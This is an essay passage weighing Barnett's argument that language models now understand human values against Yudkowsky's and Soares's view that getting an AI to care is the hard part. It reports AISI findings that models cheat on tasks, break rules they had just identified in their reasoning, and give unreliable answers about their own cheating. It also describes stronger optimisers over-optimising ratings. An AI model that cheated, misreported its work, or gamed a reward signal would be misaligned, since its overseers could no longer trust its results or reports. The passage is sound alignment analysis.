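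The replies were mostly about whether an AI would care what people intended. Yudkowsky said that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to model the world accurately. Soares recalled people assuming that an AI could work out what humans valued by reading Wikipedia and watching some of them, and that "the hard bit" would be making it care. MIRI's 2017 agenda also supports this account. In it, MIRI points out that people who learn that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction don't give up contraception, and says that an AI must also be built to pursue the goals it has worked out.

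One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of the two, Yudkowsky included, had expected AI to become so good with language so early. The timing matters for Barnett's case because good judgements are more useful if they come from a system people can still question and correct than if they arrive only with a superintelligence.

Another reply is that GPT-4 may judge ordinary cases well but still be a bad target for a powerful optimiser. A much stronger system that searched for whatever GPT-4 rates highest could over-optimise those ratings, as happens with reward models. Barnett describes the original problem as specifying something that can be optimised safely, but the evidence from GPT-4 mainly concerns answering questions and following instructions.

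### Where the complexity went

Both sides are partly right about the burning building. If you asked a current model to plan the rescue, you wouldn't have to explain that your mother should be alive and unburnt. A short request is enough for many tasks that once seemed to need an endless list of conditions. But this doesn't refute Yudkowsky's point about length, because the conditions still exist somewhere in the model's billions of numbers, which it learned from people's writing and judgements. Barnett's best point is that developers got the conditions into the model without anyone having to list them, and well before superintelligence.

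The results on cheating support the view that caring is a separate problem from understanding. If understanding were enough, models wouldn't break rules they had just identified in their own reasoning. The results also weaken Barnett's claim about usable judgements in one important case. People can usually get a sensible answer when they ask a model about an outcome in general, but AISI couldn't rely on models' answers about their own cheating.

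The history of software suggests, however, that understanding what people want was part of the difficulty. Programmers spent decades failing to write down what they wanted, and systems that can work it out from a short request are far more useful than systems that can't, and usually do roughly what people ask. The low cheating rates of some recent models also suggest that training can make a model act on what it understands much more often, at least in the situations that testers have tried.

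Researchers still disagree about how far this will hold for more powerful systems. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for colleagues at Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. One practical reason to worry, according to AISI, is that even if the rate of cheating stays the same, more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage, and an undetected cheat will count as a success.
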